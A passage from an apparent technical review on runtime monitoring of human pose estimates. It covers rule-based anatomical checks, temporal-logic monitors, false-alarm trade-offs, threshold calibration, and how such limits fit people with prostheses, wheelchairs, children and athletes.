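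The program uses the keypoints without checking them, so it cannot distinguish a lowered arm from a misplaced wrist, and the 40-second tolerance applies to both. The tolerance keeps a few bad frames from triggering a correction, but it also lets a person rest for half a minute without being corrected. The timer keeps its value during the rest, so five one-second holds with long breaks between them count as one five-second stretch. If a separate monitor removed bad frames first, the tolerance for the person could be a few seconds.

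The toe rule also measures its limit of 0.4 against the height of the image, not the body. A standing person's wrists hang above the ankles by about 45 per cent of body height. If the person fills 80 per cent of the image height, that distance is 0.36, which is under the limit, so the rule counts standing upright as touching the toes. Vogelgesang and colleagues chose the limits by hand for a prototype. In their pilot, they asked three participants for their impressions but did not measure how often the pose checks were right.

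An error in the pose estimate can easily lead a coaching program to correct someone whose technique is acceptable. In *Markerless Pose Estimation for Resistance Training Technique Assessment*, Turner, Clark and Keshtmand (2026) moved a camera about 270 degrees around a lifter holding a squat still. The knee angle from BlazePose changed substantially, most of all where a power rack hid part of the legs. The same effect explained why some acceptable squats in their video collection produced odd-looking curves.

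Using one limit for both purposes can also hide real movements. In a set of ten squats that Turner and colleagues analysed, the deepest knee bends were between 142 and 146 degrees. A limit of 150 degrees is only 4 to 8 degrees above these, and Delaplace and colleagues put the typical error for leg angles seen from the side at 5 to 6 degrees. A system that rejects every pose beyond 150 degrees could therefore drop correct frames at the bottom of the squat, the part a coach most wants to see.

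Two rules on the same angle work better than one. The monitor might first reject any bend above 165 degrees as a bad estimate, then pass the remaining poses to an exercise rule that allows bends of up to 100 degrees. A bend of 170 degrees produces no advice, or a request to move the camera. A bend of 120 degrees produces a message like the one in *Proposal and validation of a new approach in tele-rehabilitation*, "the right knee joint is bent at too large of an angle". These rules don't catch plausible errors. If the knee is bent 90 degrees but the estimate is 120, the person still gets the wrong advice.

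People adapt to feedback they do not trust. Petrevska, Wright and colleagues (2026) tried a home exercise game with three children with cerebral palsy (*Lessons learned while exploring the impact of movement-tracking feedback*). Tracking accuracy varied with the child, the exercise and the room, and the families may have ignored feedback that seemed wrong. *Patients’ experiences and usability of a self-directed m-health exercise intervention* reports that some users of an app with worn sensors accepted incorrect movements or did extra repetitions to get the app to count them after a sensor failed.

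### Model assertions

Programmers have long put assertions in their code, statements that must be true at a certain point, such as "this list is not empty". *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) extended the practice to machine learning. A model assertion is a function that takes a model's inputs and outputs, often from several recent frames, and returns a severity score. A score of 0 means the assertion abstains, and a higher score means a more serious suspected error. Only the order of the scores matters, so they need not be probabilities. For example, a forearm assertion could return the number of centimetres by which the forearm exceeds its permitted length.

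A consistency assertion checks that an object's chosen attributes stay the same across outputs. The developer writes one function that identifies the object and another that lists the attributes. If the developer also sets a time *T*, the library checks that the object does not vanish and return, or appear and vanish, within *T* seconds. For a pose, the object would be the tracked person and the attribute might be forearm length. Estimated lengths never match exactly, so the developer would have to group them into bands or write a custom test.

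Other assertions encode domain knowledge, for example that three vehicles cannot overlap heavily in an image. Joint limits are assertions of this kind.

Kang and colleagues wrote six assertions for four tasks. For each one, they picked 50 flagged cases at random and checked by hand whether the model's output was wrong:

| What triggers the assertion | Lines of code, with helper functions | Flagged outputs that were wrong |
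|---|---|---|
| A TV presenter's identity, gender or hair colour changes within a scene | 39 | 100% |
| A heart-rhythm label changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 50 | 100% |
| A vehicle vanishes briefly | 60 | 96% |
| A vehicle appears briefly | 35 | 88% |
| Three vehicles overlap heavily | 28 | 100% |
| Laser and camera detections disagree | 28 | 98% |

These are good results for so little code, but 50 correct alarms out of 50 only show that the true share of correct alarms is probably above 94 per cent. The test also did not measure how many errors the assertions missed. The news footage came from 50 hours that the team's partners already knew to be problematic, and alarms are more often right where errors are common.

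Some of the vehicle errors had confidence scores as high as the 94th percentile, so a monitor that flagged only low-confidence outputs would have missed them. The alarms also helped with training. On one street video, labelling flagged images reached a target accuracy with 40 per cent fewer labels than labelling images chosen at random or by the model's uncertainty. Retraining on automatic corrections, with no new human labels, raised the vehicle detector's score from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100, but raised accuracy on heart rhythms only from 70.7 to 72.1 per cent.

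### A rule about three stable frames

Many rules concern the order of events, and ordinary language is often vague about order. For example, the rule "after a wrist jump, three stable frames must pass before the system uses the pose again" leaves unclear whether the system may use the third stable frame or must wait for the next one.

Signal temporal logic is a notation for rules about how measured values change over time. Its basic parts are inequalities, which it joins with "and", "or" and operators for time. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, use a version that looks only at the past. In this version, $\square_{[a,b]}$ means "at every frame from *b* frames ago to *a* frames ago", and $\diamond_{[a,b]}$ means "at some frame" in that stretch. With $w_t$ for the wrist's position and $d_{\max}$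 for the largest allowed movement, the rule becomes:

$$\text{use}_t \;\rightarrow\; \square_{[0,2]}\left(\lVert w_t - w_{t-1}\rVert \le d_{\max}\right)$$

Under this rule, the system may use the pose in a frame only if the wrist stayed within the limit in that frame and the two before it. The system can therefore use the third consecutive frame within the limit. Changing the 2 to a 3 would make it wait for the fourth.

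The monitor needs three steps per frame:

1. Measure how far the wrist has moved since the previous frame.
2. If the distance exceeds the limit, set a counter to zero. Otherwise add one to it.
3. Release the pose only if the counter is at least three.

A rule about past frames suits live monitoring because the frames it needs have already arrived. If the same requirement were written about future frames, as "after a jump, the next three frames must be stable", the monitor could not confirm it until three frames later, or 120 milliseconds at 25 frames a second.

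### How far a pose is from breaking a rule

Temporal logic can also give a number, called robustness, for how comfortably a rule holds. For a single inequality it is the distance to the limit:

$$\rho_t = d_{\max} - \lVert w_t - w_{t-1}\rVert$$

The robustness is positive when the frame satisfies the rule and negative when the frame breaks it. For "and" and "at every frame", the robustness is the smallest of the values being combined. For "or" and "at some frame", it is the largest.

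For the earlier wrist example, with its limit of 16 cm per frame and two more good frames added, the values are:

| Frame | Position | Movement | Robustness of this frame | Smallest over three frames | Use the pose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 cm | – | – | – | Unknown |
| 2 | 52 cm | 2 cm | 14 | – | Unknown |
| 3 | 110 cm | 58 cm | −42 | −42 or lower | No |
| 4 | 56 cm | 54 cm | −38 | −42 | No |
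| 5 | 58 cm | 2 cm | 14 | −42 | No |
| 6 | 60 cm | 2 cm | 14 | −38 | No |
| 7 | 62 cm | 2 cm | 14 | 14 | Yes |

One bad frame makes the pose unavailable for four frames, or 160 milliseconds. Longer errors, such as the four-frame ones Hung and colleagues found in HRNet, can get through. If the wrist jumps to a wrong position and stays there, the next three frames are stable, so the monitor releases the last of the four wrong poses.

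An inaccurate pose can have high robustness. For example, a frozen estimate scores 16, the highest value possible, because it does not move. Robustness also depends on units. If a rule combines a movement limit with an angle limit, finding the smallest value may mean comparing 14 cm with 5 degrees, which have different units. Dividing each value by its own limit avoids this problem.

Keypoints are convenient for such formulas because they are already spatial measurements. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that a condition such as "the gripper is holding the object" needs an extra classifier or detector, which can add its own errors. A pose rule that depends on whether a worker is holding a tool would have the same problem.

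### When the answer is "unknown"

Frames 1 and 2 in the table have no verdict because the monitor lacks the earlier positions it needs. Frame 3 still fails because one violation breaks an "at every frame" rule. The same logic applies when a pose must satisfy several rules. The pose fails if any rule fails and passes if every rule passes; otherwise, the result is unknown.

In Kang and colleagues' scheme, a score of 0 can mean either that the assertion found nothing wrong or that it could not run. A pose monitor should report these separately. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a component report "unknown" or a degraded status whenever its assumptions fail or its uncertainty is too large. The karate app in *A pilot study of a mobile application for postural analysis* missed repetitions when an elbow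 or knee was partly hidden. With an "unknown" verdict, it could have told the user that the movement was not visible. A coaching app can give no feedback when the verdict is "unknown", but a robot beside a person has to treat that verdict as a failure.

A keypoint can also be visible but have an uncertain position. Suppose each wrist position may be wrong by up to 5 cm, so the measured movement between two frames may be wrong by up to 10 cm. If the limit is 16 cm, a measured movement of 2 cm passes because the true movement is at most 12 cm. A measured movement of 58 cm fails because the true movement is at least 48 cm. If the measured movement is 12 cm, the true movement could be anything from 2 to 22 cm, so the verdict is unknown.

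Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues, in *Predictive Zonotope Reduction*, published in September 2026, apply this idea to a simulated robot arm with five joints. Their monitor keeps a set of all the joint angles that the sensor readings allow and raises an alarm if any of them would put the arm in a forbidden region. The set is a zonotope:

$$Z = \{\,c + d_1 g_1 + \dots + d_k g_k \;:\; -1 \le d_i \le 1\,\}$$

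Here *c* is the central estimate of the angles, each *g* describes one source of error, and each *d* sets how much of that error is present.

Unlike separate ranges, a zonotope keeps track of errors that several readings share. Suppose an elbow angle has a calibration error of up to 5 degrees that is the same in every frame, plus a random error of up to 1 degree. With separate ranges, each angle is uncertain by 6 degrees and the change between two frames by 12. In a zonotope, the shared error has one *g*, which cancels in the subtraction, so the change is uncertain by only 2 degrees.

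If the true angles always lie inside the set, the monitor cannot miss a violation, and it missed none in about 700,000 monitored events. It does raise false alarms, because new readings keep adding sources of error and the program has to regularly replace the set with a simpler, larger one that touches the forbidden region more often. With the best single method of simplifying the set, the monitor raised false alarms on 29.68 per cent of the events that should have raised none. Choosing among four methods as the arm moved cut this to about 1.8 per cent. Krsmanović and colleagues used a monitor that never simplified its set as the reference, so these figures exclude false alarms that even the full set would have caused.

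The guarantee is hard to transfer to human poses because a pose estimator has no error bound comparable to a joint sensor's known tolerances. A left-right swap, for example, can move an ankle by 60 cm. If the set were large enough to include such errors, nearly every verdict would be "unknown".

Hoxha and colleagues use a statistical bound instead. They compare a network's predictions with true values in calibration recordings and find a margin that covers the errors in a chosen share of cases, such as 95 per cent. Taking the smallest or largest of several values never increases the worst error, so the same margin gives a lower bound on the robustness of a whole formula. The bound becomes less reliable the more the calibration recordings differ from the setting where the monitor runs.

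### What a proof about the monitor covers

A monitor is a program too and can contain mistakes. Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, wrote a monitor for robot cells in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Its inputs include the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed, the contact force and an emergency signal. It compares them with the designer's limits to find the level of risk, and then chooses an action:

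| Risk | Permitted actions | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | All four | Continue |
| Warning | Slow down, protective stop, emergency stop | Slow down |
| Danger | Protective stop, emergency stop | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency stop | Emergency stop |

Rashid proved that the monitor never chooses an action the table forbids, lets the robot continue normally only when the risk is "safe", and always chooses the mildest permitted action. The proofs apply to the same definitions that run as the program, so there is no separate version of the code that might behave differently.

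The theorems hold for every set of inputs and limits, including wrong ones. Suppose the warning distance is 1.5 m, and a pose estimate puts a worker's hand 2 m away when it is actually 1 m away. If the monitor detects no other problem, it classifies the risk as "safe" and the robot continues, as proved. The theorems would also hold for a stop distance of 1 mm. Rashid leaves each installation to validate its limits, and the proofs do not cover how sensors are read. The monitor has run on seven written scenarios but not yet on a live sensor stream or a real robot.

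It also evaluates each moment separately, so the rule about three stable frames would need an extension with its own proofs. A designer could add the pose monitor's verdict as an input and prove that the robot never continues normally when that verdict is "unknown", which would rule out one dangerous programming mistake.

### Who writes the rules

Many teams that run machine learning systems have never written down what they know about correct outputs. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 people from banking, e-commerce, and financial and industrial technology. Explicit rules from domain knowledge, such as a valid range for a customer's age, came up in only two groups. In five, at least part of this knowledge existed only in people's heads, and one participant described colleagues as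 "our monitoring tool".

One team expected about 5 per cent of its model's predictions to be positive. If the figure jumped to 20 per cent, the team would conclude that something was wrong with either the population or the model. As with the knee rule, the team could not tell which from the alarm alone. Some teams wanted to write more detailed rules about how a model should behave in particular situations. According to Leest and colleagues, the hard part is getting the knowledge from experts and deciding which rules are worth writing, since no list can cover every case.

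Zheng and colleagues propose that language models draft the rules from documents, regulations and recordings. The model would translate its source into a small formal language. Other programs would then check whether the draft is grammatical, consistent with the existing rules and physically possible, and people would review it. Each rule would include a record of its source, its assumptions and the checks it has passed. *Video2STL* (2026) explores a related approach for robot learning. A model that handles images and text writes temporal-logic formulas, and the numbers in them come from recordings of experts. Limits set this way reflect how the experts moved and may not suit a patient.

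Automatic checks cannot determine what a rule's author meant. From the sentence about three stable frames, a language model could produce a formula with $\square_{[0,2]}$ or one with $\square_{[0,3]}$. Both are grammatical, consistent and physically possible. In the wrist example, the formula with [0,2] releases the pose at frame 7, while the one with [0,3] waits until frame 8. The longer wait would also have blocked the four-frame HRNet error. A reviewer who sees both formulas run on the same recording can choose between them without reading the notation.

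## Setting thresholds, and the people and movements they do not fit

Every rule needs numerical thresholds, which a designer can take from body-measurement tables and physiology, from motion laboratory recordings, from the estimator's output on good data, or from the person being monitored. Each source leaves out some people and movements. The thresholds also determine how often the monitor raises false alarms.

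### Four sources of limits

Published tables of body proportions are the quickest source of thresholds. Sugiyama and colleagues took theirs from a 1999 study of Korean adults. In units of trunk length, the top of the head is 0.362 above the neck and the ankles are 2.283 below it. Their ground-contact rule allows 20 per cent either way, so it flags a frame when both feet are less than 1.83 or more than 2.74 units below the neck. The table does not account for age or sex. Young children have shorter legs relative to their trunks, so their correct poses lie closer to the lower limit. An adult with a 50 cm trunk breaks the rule by squatting with a straight back until the neck is 23 cm lower than when standing. This matters little in a study of walking, but it would make the rule useless in a gym.

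Joint limits are harder to copy because instruments define the angles differently. Sugiyama and colleagues compared OpenPose's joint ranges with published ranges from body-worn gyroscopes and found shifts of about 10 to 20 degrees. At the right hip, nearly all of the difference was in the backward swing. With anomalies removed, the thigh's farthest backward swing averaged 28 degrees in OpenPose, compared with 14 for the gyroscopes, while the forward swing was 24 degrees, compared with 26.

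Suppose a designer uses the gyroscope figures and sets the backward limit at 19 degrees, two standard deviations beyond their mean. If OpenPose's values follow a normal distribution, about 94 per cent of the walkers would exceed that limit during a single gait cycle. Widening both limits by 15 degrees would prevent most of these alarms, but it would loosen the forward limit unnecessarily.

Recordings from motion laboratories show only what the people recorded can do. The 117 validation studies that Delaplace and colleagues reviewed give an idea of who usually takes part. The median study had 17 participants, about 19 per cent included patients, and only one took place in a home. If a designer uses the smallest and largest joint angles among 17 people as limits, the next person from the same population has a 2 in 18 (11 per cent) chance of falling outside them. Reducing that chance to 0.1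 per cent would take recordings of 1,999 people.

Computation cannot make up for people missing from the data. *Data-Driven Approach to Simulating Realistic Human Joint Constraints* (2017) describes a network that learned which poses are possible from randomly generated examples, each labelled by Akhter and Black's validity test. The network's boundary between possible and impossible poses is smoother than the test's, but the network also learns the test's mistakes.

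Limits taken from the estimator's own output avoid the hip problem because they already include its bias. Sugiyama and colleagues recommend this approach for OpenPose. But it works only if someone has confirmed that the output was good, and the limits may no longer fit after an update changes where the network places the hips.

Calibrating to one person takes the most effort. For *Learning Realistic Joint Space Boundaries for Range of Motion Analysis* (2023), people with healthy and impaired arms performed eight standard clinical movements, such as bending the elbow and turning the palm over. They then explored the space around them with the arm while an operator demonstrated movements to copy. The clinical movements give the range of each joint separately, and the free exploration shows which combinations of the arm's seven joint angles that person can reach.

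### How false alarms add up

Suppose a monitor runs 30 checks on every frame and each check wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of good frames. If the checks fail independently, the share of good frames with at least one flag is:

$$1 - 0.999^{30} = 0.0296$$

That is about 3 per cent of frames, or 44 a minute at 25 frames a second. In practice the checks overlap, because a slightly long forearm can break the length, symmetry and proportion rules at once. If all 30 checks always failed on the same frames, the monitor would flag only 1.5 frames a minute. The true combined rate is between these two figures, so designers should measure it on real recordings.

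A low false-alarm rate takes a long time to confirm. If a factory will accept one false alarm per eight-hour shift, the monitor may wrongly flag only one frame in 720,000. Even if false alarms occur at random, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor meets this target takes 24 hours of correct poses without an alarm.

A persistence rule reduces false alarms by requiring several flagged frames in a row. With three frames, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.0296³, or about 0.000026, which gives roughly two false alarms an hour. The alarm comes 80 milliseconds after the first flagged frame, and a wrist moving at 3 m/s travels 24 cm in that time.

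This calculation wrongly assumes that frames are independent. A person who holds an awkward pose in one frame is usually still holding it in the next. Suppose a flagged frame has a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another, and the overall share of flagged frames is still 3 per cent. A quarter of all runs of flagged frames then last at least three frames, and the monitor raises more than 300 false alarms an hour.

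Persistence also makes the monitor miss real errors, including any that last only one or two frames. It can miss longer errors too, because a wrist that spends ten frames in the wrong place breaks a jump rule only at the start and the end, which produces two isolated flags and no alarm. Persistence therefore suits length and angle rules, while a jump rule has to act on a single flag.

### When errors are rare, most alarms are false

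The share of alarms that are true depends on how common errors are. With *π* as the share of estimates that are wrong, it is:

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)}$$

In the Nagoya simulation, the monitor had a sensitivity of 82.6 per cent and a specificity of 95.1 per cent. If 1 per cent of estimates are wrong, then in every 10,000 estimates the monitor flags 83 of the 100 wrong ones and 485 of the 9,900 correct ones. Only about one in seven of those 568 alarms is correct.

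Such a monitor can still be useful. Of the estimates it accepts, 0.18 per cent are wrong, compared with 1 per cent of all estimates, but it also discards nearly 5 per cent of the correct ones. For half the alarms to be true, the specificity would have to rise to 99.2 per cent.

### What misses and false alarms cost

Choosing a threshold means deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. In an example rule that checks forearm length, 1 per cent of estimates are assumed to be wrong. Correct estimates vary around the person's true length with a standard deviation of 10 mm, close to the figure for MixSTE, and wrong estimates have a standard deviation of 50 mm. The table shows the results for 10,000 frames. Its last three columns give the weighted total of false alarms and misses, with each false alarm counted as 1.

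| Permitted deviation | Misses | False alarms | A miss costs 1 | A miss costs 10 | A miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | 31 | 450 | 480 | 760 | 3,600 |
| 30 mm | 45 | 27 | 72 | 480 | 4,500 |
| 40 mm | 58 | 1 | 58 | 580 | 5,800 |

The best of these limits is 40 mm if a miss is no worse than a false alarm, 30 mm if it is ten times as bad, and 20 mm if it is a hundred times as bad. The first case might apply to a fitness app and the last to a robot cell.

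Some monitors output a probability *p* that the estimate is wrong, as the logistic regression of Chan does for rigid objects. If the probability is reliable, the monitor should raise an alarm whenever silence has the higher expected cost:

$$p \, C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\, C_{\text{false}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

When a miss costs a hundred times as much as a false alarm, this means an alarm at any probability above 1 per cent.

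Chan instead chose the threshold that gave the highest sum of accuracy and F1 score on the training data. In the forearm example, this method would choose 30 mm regardless of how harmful misses and false alarms are. Chan notes that accuracy is a poor guide when errors are rare. A monitor that never raises an alarm would be correct on 99 per cent of these frames, while the 20 mm limit, which is the best choice when misses are very harmful, is correct on only 95 per cent.

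### Testing a threshold on new people

A threshold nearly always performs better on the data used to set it than on new data. If a designer records 1,000 good frames and uses the largest forearm length among them as the limit, the false-alarm rate on those frames is zero. On new frames of the same kind, the expected rate is 1 in 1,001, or about 1.5 false alarms a minute at 25 frames per second. At that frame rate, 1,000 frames are 40 seconds of video, perhaps of one person in one shirt, so the false-alarm rate could be much higher for someone else.

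For this reason the test data should come from other people and other recordings, not from other frames of the same video. For example, in *A graph-based approach can improve keypoint detection of complex poses*, Zwölfer, Heinrich and colleagues (2023) describe a program that corrects keypoints in videos of ski accidents. They chose its three settings on 805 frames from eight videos and tested it on 658 frames from eight others.

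Faulty labels in the reference data can distort both the limits and the test. In *The Influence of Faulty Labels in Data Sets on Human Pose Estimation*, Schwarz, Hernadi and colleagues (2024) had three people check samples of about 160 annotated poses from each of two standard photograph collections, COCO and MPII. They found wrong positions and left-right swaps in about 2 per cent, a rough figure given the small samples. In the full collections, between 3 and 4 per cent of keypoints lay outside the box drawn around the person they belonged to.

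A few bad labels can shift a limit a long way. Suppose a set of forearms averages 25 cm with a standard deviation of 1 cm, so a limit set three standard deviations above the mean is 28 cm. If 2 per cent of the labels wrongly put the forearm at 50 cm, that limit rises to 36 cm. The upper end of a range covering the central 95 per cent moves only from 27.0 to 27.6 cm. A range covering the central 99 per cent would stretch to about 50 cm, because it excludes only the top 0.5 per cent of lengths and the bad labels make up 2 per cent.

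Cleaning the data can also remove correct labels. Schwarz and colleagues flag a label when its distances from the outputs of five pose networks are unusual. If all five networks fail on a gymnast's handstand, the method may remove a correct label, and limits set on the cleaned data would then be too narrow for gymnasts.

### Missing limbs and wheelchairs

Most anatomical rules assume two arms and two legs with the usual joints, but a running blade has no ankle. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs*, point out that standard estimators place the missing joints on the device. A rule that checks shin length then measures part of the blade.

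The rules can also miss errors when the pose estimate comes from a parametric body model. In *Prosthesis-Aware 3D Human Pose Estimation*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) recorded six people who use running blades and found that SAM 3D Body outputs a natural leg in place of the blade. If that leg has a normal length, it passes the anatomical rules even though the person doesn't have it.

Estimates of the joints that did exist were also less accurate for some people. The mean per-joint position error (MPJPE) ranged from 60 to 83 mm for the four people with one amputated leg and was 83 and 102 mm for the two with both legs amputated. When Wen and colleagues also rotated and scaled each estimate to fit the true pose, the average error was 51 mm in both groups. The extra error was therefore mostly in the body's overall size and orientation, which proportion rules cannot detect. AJAHR, an estimator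 designed for amputees, had a larger average error than SAM 3D Body (125 mm compared with 78 mm), partly because it mistook hidden natural limbs for missing ones.

Qi and colleagues suggest labelling every joint as biological, prosthetic or absent. A monitor could then skip the rules for an absent ankle and report them as "not tested". It could also check that the labels agree, since an arm that ends above the elbow cannot have a natural wrist. Their best network recognised 92.3 per cent of prosthetic joints and 85.9 per cent of absent ones, so a monitor that relied on its labels would treat about one absent joint in seven as present.

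The estimator often fails to detect wheelchair users, which leaves the monitor with no pose to check. *WheelPose* (2024) tested a standard network on 2,464 images of wheelchair users from online videos. The network's average precision, on a 100-point scale, was 63.1 for keypoints but only 35.2 for detecting the person. Training on computer-generated images of wheelchair users raised these scores to as much as 68.0 and 69.8, respectively.

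*WheelPose* also asked 13 wheelchair users how easily they could perform various movements, and seven mentioned their range of motion. One had limited ability to raise the hands overhead or put them behind the back. Limits set for people without this impairment would rarely cause false alarms for this person, but they would accept a wrong estimate that showed both arms high in the air.

New recordings do not always fill the gap. For *SAFER-Activities*, Lamsal, Wickramatilake and colleagues (2026) collected 66 hours of video of falls and everyday activities, including 840 camera views of falls from wheelchairs. For safety, adults aged 18 to 58 acted the falls, and none of them regularly used a wheelchair. Speed limits taken from these videos would describe acted falls by healthy adults.

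### Stiff joints, loose joints, children and athletes

A contracture is a permanent tightening that keeps a joint from moving through its full range. Suppose a patient's elbow stops 30 degrees short of straight. If the estimator outputs a straight arm and the forearm is 26 cm long, the estimated wrist is 13 cm from its true position. The general elbow limit accepts this pose, but a limit measured on this patient would reject it.

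Hypermobile joints can cause false alarms. Some people can bend their elbows 15 degrees past straight, so a monitor that sets the limit at straight raises an alarm whenever they fully extend an arm. The tolerances in *HumanScore* allow 18.75 degrees, which is enough only if the estimate is accurate. A 5-degree overestimate would put the angle at 20 degrees and trigger an alarm. Akhter and Black's gymnasts and martial artists also exceeded limits learned from the standard CMU recordings.

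Adult limits set in centimetres do not suit children, and scaling them to body size only partly solves the problem. At 25 frames a second, the jump limit of half a trunk length per frame allows speeds up to 6.25 m/s for an adult, but only 3.75 m/s for a child with a 30 cm trunk. If the foot swings forwards about twice as fast as the body moves, as it does in walking, a child running at 2 m/s swings each foot at about 4 m/s, and the rule would flag correct poses.

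*AthleticsPose* (2025) contains about 500,000 frames of track and field athletes on an outdoor field. Their joints reached much higher speeds and accelerations than those in other widely used pose datasets, so speed and acceleration limits based on those datasets would reject many of the athletes' correct poses.

### Skiers who fall

Falls are difficult for the rules and the estimator at the same time. Zwölfer, Wandt and colleagues (2021), in *Improved 2D Keypoint Detection in Out-of-Balance and Fall Situations*, labelled 533 images from seven videos of ski racers who injured a knee ligament. Each video begins with normal skiing, continues as the racer loses balance and ends in the fall. They ran two estimators, DCPose and AlphaPose, and counted a keypoint as correct if it was within 20 per cent of the torso's size from the label. The table also gives the results from the test videos in their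 larger study of 2023:

| Estimator and study | Normal skiing | Out of balance | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCPose, 2021 | 91% | 86% | 51% |
| AlphaPose, 2021 | 93% | 87% | 64% |
| DCPose, 2023 | 87% | 84% | 43% |
| AlphaPose, 2023 | 92% | 88% | 58% |

Accuracy dropped slightly while the racers were struggling to stay upright, then sharply when they fell. Snow spray and the racers' own bodies hid some joints, and many racers were sideways or upside down, which is rare in training data. In many frames of the falls, the estimators found no keypoints.

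Zwölfer and colleagues then rotated each video in steps of 10 degrees, ran the estimator on every version and combined the results using a simple motion forecast. In the 2021 study, this raised DCPose's share of correct keypoints in falls from 51 to 72 per cent, so the network could locate many of the joints once the racer appeared closer to upright. The team had chosen the program's settings on the same images, which may have overstated the gain. The 2023 test showed a similar gain, from 43 to 66 per cent, though some of its videos may have come from the first study.

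If a monitor had the Nagoya sensitivity and specificity on DCPose's 2021 results, 62 per cent of its alarms would be correct in normal skiing and 94 per cent in falls. But 15 per cent of the keypoints it accepted in falls would be wrong, compared with under 2 per cent in normal skiing.

The specificity would probably drop, however, because a falling racer's real limbs also move and bend in unusual ways. At 60 per cent, the monitor would discard 40 per cent of the correct keypoints, and 22 per cent of the keypoints it accepted would be wrong. These losses would occur during the seconds that an injury researcher most wants to see.

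Whether that loss matters depends on the task. Zwölfer and colleagues considered even the improved keypoints too inaccurate for a biomechanical analysis of the injury. Detecting a fall requires much less accuracy. A program that Lamsal and colleagues trained on pose estimates found 94.8 per cent of the falls in a separate collection, staged at home and in similar rooms, and 98.9 per cent of its detections were correct. A monitor that discarded every odd-looking pose could remove the data such a program needs to detect falls.

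### One set of limits or many

Using the same wide limits for everyone is simple and avoids many false alarms for people with unusual bodies. It also lets more errors through, to a degree that depends on the rule. Suppose a worker's forearm is 26 cm long and lies flat across the camera's view. A range of 20 to 32 cm for all adults accepts a depth error of up to 19 cm at the wrist, while a personal range of 23 to 29 cm accepts up to 13 cm. Halving the range reduces the largest accepted error by only about a third, because a depth error at a right angle to the forearm changes its estimated length slowly at first.

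Using separate limits for each group requires knowing which group a person belongs to. Inferring the group from the estimator's output is risky when the estimator is least accurate for the people concerned, as AJAHR's mistakes about missing limbs show. Wen and colleagues entered each person's amputation by hand. Two amputees whom the *WheelPose* team interviewed wanted to enter this themselves in a settings panel, and one also wanted an option to include or leave out the artificial limb. Group limits can still fit an individual poorly, since two people with the same diagnosis may have very different ranges of movement.

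Personal limits work best when the same person returns, as in a clinic, though a monitor can also learn bone lengths while it runs. Such limits suit bone lengths better than joint angles. An adult's forearm stays the same length for years, but a patient in therapy may regain 20 degrees of motion at the elbow, and a monitor using limits from the first visit would then flag the recovery as an error. A fall can also force a joint beyond the range recorded during calibration. A sensible compromise is to use personal lengths where calibration is possible, keep angle and speed limits wide, and switch off rules for joints that a person does not have.

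An average false-alarm rate can hide the fact that a monitor's limits do not fit some people. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of frames for most users but 50 per cent for the 2 per cent who use a prosthesis, its average rate is only 1.1 per cent. A test that reports the rate for each person would show that the system is unusable for some people.

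## Rule checks compared with confidence scores and learned monitors

Anatomical and kinematic rules need only the pose. A rule about forearm length applies the same check in any lighting and works with any estimator that outputs the same keypoints. But it cannot compare the pose with the image, so it accepts plausible poses that anyone looking at the image can see are wrong. Other monitors use the image itself or the numbers that the estimator calculates before it outputs a pose.

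### The 2012 evaluator

In *Has My Algorithm Succeeded?* (2012), Jammalamadaka, Zisserman and colleagues were the first to treat checking human poses as a problem of its own. They argued that checking a pose is easier than finding one, because the checker only has to decide whether a pose is right, while the estimator has to choose from an enormous number of poses.

The team tested four estimators that calculated the probability of every position for each body part. An estimate was usually good when these probabilities formed one narrow peak, and usually bad when they formed several peaks or spread widely. The evaluator took 49 measurements from these outputs and ten from the window around the person, such as how far the window extended past the edge of the image and how much it overlapped with other people's windows. A linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the measurements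 with a threshold, learned its weights from poses that the team had compared with hand annotations.

The evaluator's AUROC was between 0.815 and 0.916 across the four estimators, compared with 0.562 to 0.816 for the estimators' own scores. It helped most where the estimator's own score was close to chance, and the gain was only 0.03 for the most accurate estimator. None of the 59 measurements was an anatomical rule. Only 10 to 17 per cent of the test poses were correct, whereas a modern monitor usually has to find a few bad poses among many good ones.

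### Jumps, confidence and posture in mice

Biderman, Whiteway and colleagues (2024) directly compared rules with confidence scores in *Lightning Pose*. They filmed mice running on a wheel, with a mirror that gave the camera a second view from below. They trained a network on only 75 labelled frames, ran it on mice it had not been trained on, and measured how strongly several warning signs correlated with the true error. The distance a keypoint had moved since the previous frame had a correlation of 0.26 with the error. The network's confidence correlated more strongly, at −0.54, with lower confidence accompanying larger errors.

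A posture score did best, at 0.91. Like the posture check of Ulutas and colleagues, it uses principal component analysis to measure how unusual a pose is, so it is a plausibility check learned from examples instead of anatomical tables. But the score covered keypoints from both views, so it also tested whether the views agreed. A test of that agreement alone reached 0.88, so a posture score from a single view would probably fall below 0.91.

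The jump test and the confidence scores gave weak results because the network often confused a front paw with a hind paw. Its confidence stayed above 0.9 in most of those frames, and the jump test reacted only when the keypoint switched paws, not while it stayed on the wrong one.

A learned posture score could also reject rare but real postures. To test this, Biderman and colleagues inspected the 100 least plausible frames from well-trained networks in each of three collections. They found true errors in 85 frames of the running mice, 87 of a swimming fish and all 100 of a pair of mice filmed from above. The pair was filmed from a single view, so extreme implausibility can be a reliable sign of error even without a mirror to provide a second view. These counts do not measure how many errors had ordinary scores.

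### Five monitors of one body network

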